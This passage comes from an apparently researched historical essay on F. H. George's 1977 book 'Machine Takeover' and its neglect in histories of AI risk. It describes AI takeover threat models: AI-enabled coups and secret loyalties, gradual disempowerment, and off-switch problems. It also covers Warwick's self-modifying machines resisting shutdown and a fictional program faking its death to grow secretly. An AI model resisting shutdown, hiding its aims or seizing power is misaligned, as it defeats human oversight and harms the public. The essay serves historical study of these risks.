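If so, Will had heard most of George's worries before he read them. The group's list of risks included the "loss of freedom through transfer of decision-taking from people to machines" and the loss of control over systems too complex to understand. It also included aids for "political megalomaniacs", and a "democratic tyranny" that would use better techniques to detect, persuade and coerce people. Both halves of George's book are there. The researchers even suggested a remedy for the megalomaniacs, in which the state would monitor and control access to large databases. (This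 assumes that the megalomaniac is not already running the state.)

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, described how people might lose control. Separate computer networks would run a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. Engineers would link them, and later add the ability to plan and make decisions. The city's people could end up depending on a system that nobody fully understood or controlled. This combines Butler's worry about dependence on machines with Weizenbaum's about programs that nobody understands. Michie suggested auditing programs, building other programs that could explain them, and teaching their users.

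The group nevertheless recommended no action. Its members jointly acknowledged that the social consequences of computing were increasingly important, but concluded that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that 1972 was too early. She argues that Michie was protecting his funding, which he knew the Lighthill report was about to threaten, and that McCarthy trusted AI itself to work out the consequences of different policies.

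Powell's charge is stronger against the group than against McCarthy. McCarthy thought human-level AI might be five years away or five hundred, and that people would know far more about the right policy once they understood how to build it. That is a reasonable argument for waiting on some questions, but not all. McCarthy himself had noticed that a machine built to make its designer press a reward button might more easily control the designer than please him, though he dismissed the work of the day as too primitive to be dangerous. His argument for waiting does not apply to data banks, which already existed and needed no intelligent machine before a law could set out who was allowed to use them.

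Michie also gave the people at the villa a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. Powell identifies it as the survey that also went to 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. Michie published the results of this larger poll in Nature. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would improve human intellectual and cultural life. Nearly all thought human-level machines were at least 20 years away, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarises the answers as roughly evenly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer.

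Michie did not report how he chose the 67 people he polled, how many of them answered the question about takeover, or what counted as a "substantial" risk. But almost half of the specialists who answered thought the risk was more than negligible. Will could reasonably doubt that the components of intelligence were ready in 1977, but the fear of a machine takeover was fairly common among people who built the machines.

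Very little came of it. Good had hoped in 1970 that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried to hold a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He invited a historian and Shirley Williams, then a Labour cabinet minister. Powell found that Michie could not get enough money or participants. The banker from the first meeting told him there "seemed rather little support" among the others for continuing.

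## What the book anticipated and how seldom it is cited

In the 1970s Michie could not get enough money to study the dangers of machine intelligence. Researchers now work full time on the dangers that the sources on George's book mention: the misuse of personal data, totalitarian rule and a society run by machines. Novelists had feared all of these long before 1977, so George deserves more credit where he described the same steps towards a danger that researchers describe today than where he only feared the same outcome.

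### Data banks and manipulation

Others had worried about data banks before George. Müller (2022) writes in *The history of digital ethics* that in the 1960s, when offices began to process data by computer, people were already worried about privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information. In 1968 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked how people could keep their freedom from "the control of anonymous powers" in a world of computers. He proposed a Hippocratic oath for scientists.

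Even so, George's basic mechanism has aged well. Whoever holds records about people has some power over them, and there are now far more records. In 1977 somebody usually had to type each fact into a data bank. Müller points out that people now spend much of their lives on commercial platforms, where whatever they do is already data, and that data has become a valuable commodity. Most of the trade in it is legal, though, and involves little blackmail.

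The publisher's description of George's book mentions people who manipulate others without their knowledge, but not how they do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests a method. A website can already show two versions of a page to different visitors and keep whichever holds their attention longer. AI systems could write and test vastly more versions, and so find weaknesses in people's judgement that nobody knew about. The paper also suggests that the public might not catch on in time, because people took decades to grow wary of spam and online propaganda, and AI could produce new tricks faster than they learn to recognise the old ones. Nothing like this appears in the sources on George's book, so its treatment of manipulation resembles the paper's only in theme.

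### Totalitarian rule

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) studies how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. Its summary on the Effective Altruism Forum starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

A newsletter version, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, lists three things that would make such a coup easier:

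- Leaders could make a whole AI workforce loyal to them alone.
- Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers.

The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and Forethought thinks they could succeed even in established democracies.

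George's preface blames the same motive, greed for power, in people who have gained better ways to process information, and any of these plotters would fit that description. But a ruler can use a data bank only to identify his enemies, and he still needs people to arrest them. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and files on millions of people, but this did not save the state in 1989. George's argument comes close to the modern one only if he thought intelligent machines would replace the officials. That is a reasonable way to connect the two halves of his book, but Will does not report that George made the connection. George's argument therefore certainly shares the modern one's theme and motive, and possibly its mechanism.

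The later debate also helps with a question Will's summary leaves unclear, which is whether people or machines would rule. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that a person who attempts such a coup makes it easy for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter has to trust them to carry it out and can't easily use other people to control them at the same time. If so, a human dictatorship could turn into a machine one, and George would have had good reason to fear both.

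### A computer-controlled society

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden seizure. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's labour and thought. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, which most people fund from their wages, is about 70%.

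AI could weaken both. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on work. It then has to keep its people healthy, educated and fairly willing to work. If taxes on AI companies instead brought in 95% of its revenue and taxes on work only 5%, a general strike would hardly hurt it, and it would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

Competition drives the change. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to a firm that lets faster and cheaper AI decide, so even managers who dislike the result have to go along. The firms that gain can then spend their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to stop them. Economic growth may hide this, because people can become richer while losing influence.

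George's preface, which describes changes that happen "without our awareness", fits this picture in theme. The cover of *Man the Machine* is closer in mechanism, because people there hand over their chores and information bit by bit. But the cover includes nothing like competition, which explains why people would not simply take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues' account also does not depend on greed. They note that the debate often focuses on power passing to a few people, and argue that much of that power could pass to AI systems instead.

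Their argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to an assumption shared by several gradual scenarios that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose control. This assumption may not hold, because chip factories need electricity, trade and working courts. If AI wears down the institutions that provide these, its own progress may stall.

It also matters whether people hand AI a task, such as driving a car, or a role in governing, such as deciding who may drive. The drones on the 1979 cover only do chores, while the "electronic brains" control information, which is much closer to governing.

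### Ideas missing from accounts of the book

Badly specified goals, machines that improve themselves, machines that deceive people, and technical safeguards are all central to current research on AI safety, but none of them appears in Will's review, the preface, the publisher's description or the chapter titles. George may still have discussed some of them, since his last chapter, "The golden road", could contain proposals that these sources don't mention.

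Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, gives examples of what such research involves. In one, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable AI is given the task of making a million paperclips and then stopping. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting and eventually has a reason to turn the whole planet into a counting machine, even though nobody involved is greedy.

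A second example is the off switch. Nate Soares and colleagues considered an AI that places some value on people pressing its shutdown button. If the value is too low, the AI resists. If it is too high, the AI tries to make people press the button. If the AI is indifferent to whether they press it, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever those risks don't pay off. The cover of *Man the Machine* does not explain why people could not just switch off the drones, and this work shows how hard it is to build a machine that lets them.

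### Histories of AI risk

Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, published the same year as George's book, 1977, contains two of the four ideas. In it, a program spreads from computer to computer and works out how to make itself more intelligent. It then fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before it turns on people. Luke Muehlhauser made the novel the 1977 entry in his 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and left George out.

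Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete and included only significant new ideas. When a reader suggested the film *The Terminator*, he replied that it had introduced no important new idea that he could think of. George's book would probably not have qualified either, because the timeline already includes an earlier argument that AI leads to dictatorship, from Cecil Maxwell Cade's *Other Worlds Than Ours* (1966). Cade argued that a government with a superhuman machine will want its advice on national policy. If officials withhold data, the advice gets worse, but if they withhold nothing, they have practically handed the country to the machine. He thought countries that handed over control would dominate those that didn't, until one central authority ruled the whole earth.

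Cade assumes that the machine's advice is good, since a country that obeyed a foolish machine would fall behind. Even so, his argument is better than anything Will reports from George. Cade explains why access to data and machine intelligence would together lead to dictatorship, and he published his argument eleven years before George's book.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* also has no entry for Wiener or Weizenbaum, so George's absence is only weak evidence about his importance. Later histories add less evidence than their number suggests, because some of them copy Muehlhauser and would have missed George if he did. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a wiki article by pedrochaves, summarises Muehlhauser's work and does not mention George. The *Timeline of AI safety* aims to cover important speculation and fiction before 2000 "as comprehensively as possible", but its 1977 entry is again Ryan's novel,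 in Muehlhauser's words, and five other entries carry the same reference. It adds Wiener's 1960 article, but not Weizenbaum's book.

Other histories had different purposes. Burden writes about dangers comparable to human extinction, and his section on early ideas goes from Good and Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1974, to Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) deals mainly with older writing on machines that evolve, and names Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom for the computer age. Müller covers the subjects of the first half of George's book and quotes Wiener on control, but does not cite George. He adds that nobody has yet written a detailed history of digital ethics.

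### Citations

*Frank Honywill George*, a profile on the ranking site AcademicInfluence, listed six citations of *Machine Takeover* on 14 November 2025. Some of his other works did better:

| Work, with the date in the profile | Citations |
|---|---|
| The Brain as a Computer (1973) | 40 |
| Minds, Machines and Gödel (1962) | 24 |
| Automation, Cybernetics and Society (1960) | 14 |
| Philosophical Foundations of Cybernetics (1979) | 14 |
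| Machine Takeover (1977) | 6 |
| Science and the Crisis in Society (1970) | 6 |
| Computers, Science and Society (1959) | 0 |

Four more entries from 1977 match the titles of the four parts of *Machine Takeover*, and together they add one citation. The whole profile has about 250 citations.

These numbers are rough. The profile does not name the index behind them, and it dates *Computers, Science and Society* to 1959, about eleven years too early. Forty also seems low for a book that, according to Elstob, had a great impact, so the index probably misses many citations in older books. The comparison between works is more reliable than the totals, and it shows that researchers cited George much more on brains and logic than on the dangers of computers.

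The profile does not list the citing works either. The six writers may have been interested in data banks, intelligent machines or neither. A low count also doesn't prove that few people read the book, since ordinary readers don't publish citations and Pergamon sold it as a cheap paperback as well as in cloth.

### Warwick's *March of the Machines*

Twenty years after George's book, another British professor of cybernetics warned of machine takeover. Kevin Warwick, of the University of Reading, published *March of the Machines* in 1997, the year George died. Its original subtitle was *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*.

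Warwick thought a takeover was almost inevitable once machines became more intelligent than people. Companies would keep automating to save money, and arms races would push armies to give weapons more autonomy. He also explained how machines could resist being turned off without anyone designing them to. Some machines that modify themselves will by chance develop a "will to survive", and people will fail to switch those off. If 10 machines in 1,000 resist and people switch off half of the others each year, then after ten years all 10 are still running, along with about one of the other 990.

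The sources on George lack this kind of argument, but it has a gap. Engineers who noticed a machine resisting them would try much harder to destroy it, and would build more of the obedient ones. Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, added that people could use other machines against any that resisted. John Durant complained in the New Statesman that Warwick wrote about machines as if they were people. For example, Warwick had suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match.

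The publisher of Warwick's book promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which did not happen. Its other prediction, robots more intelligent than humans in ten to 50 years, was much better. The book gave a proper argument for its takeover warning and got plenty of attention in the British press, but the *Timeline of AI safety* leaves Warwick out as well.

### Why so few people cite George

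None of these sources explains the neglect, so any explanation is conjecture. The most likely one is that George offered no new argument to quote. This would fit Muehlhauser's rule and the popular press's habit of looking for the first person to have had an idea. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* credits Wiener, while Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, credits Butler, who wrote more than a century before George. But this explanation relies on Will's short review, and he may have left out good arguments from the book.

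The decline of cybernetics is probably another reason the book is seldom cited. George's department lost its independence in the early 1980s, and with it the students most likely to read and cite him. But the decline did not stop later writers from rediscovering Wiener, so it can't fully explain the lack of citations.

George may also have published slightly too soon. Müller thinks Deborah Johnson was probably the first to use the term "computer ethics", in 1978, and he dates the first textbook to 1985. By the time there were courses that might have assigned George's book, it was eight years old and did not mention the microprocessor. Its age matters because Will valued it chiefly as a guide to other people's work on the subject, and such guides go out of date quickly. A warning can last longer, and people still quote Butler's even though he wrote about steamships.

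Lack of access is the weakest explanation for why the book is so seldom cited. Muehlhauser compiled his timeline two years before Elsevier's e-book appeared, so he would have needed a printed copy, but he found Good's equally obscure 1970 paper. Later historians had less excuse, since Elsevier was still selling George's book in June 2026 and Texas A&M University's library lists its copy as available, in remote storage.
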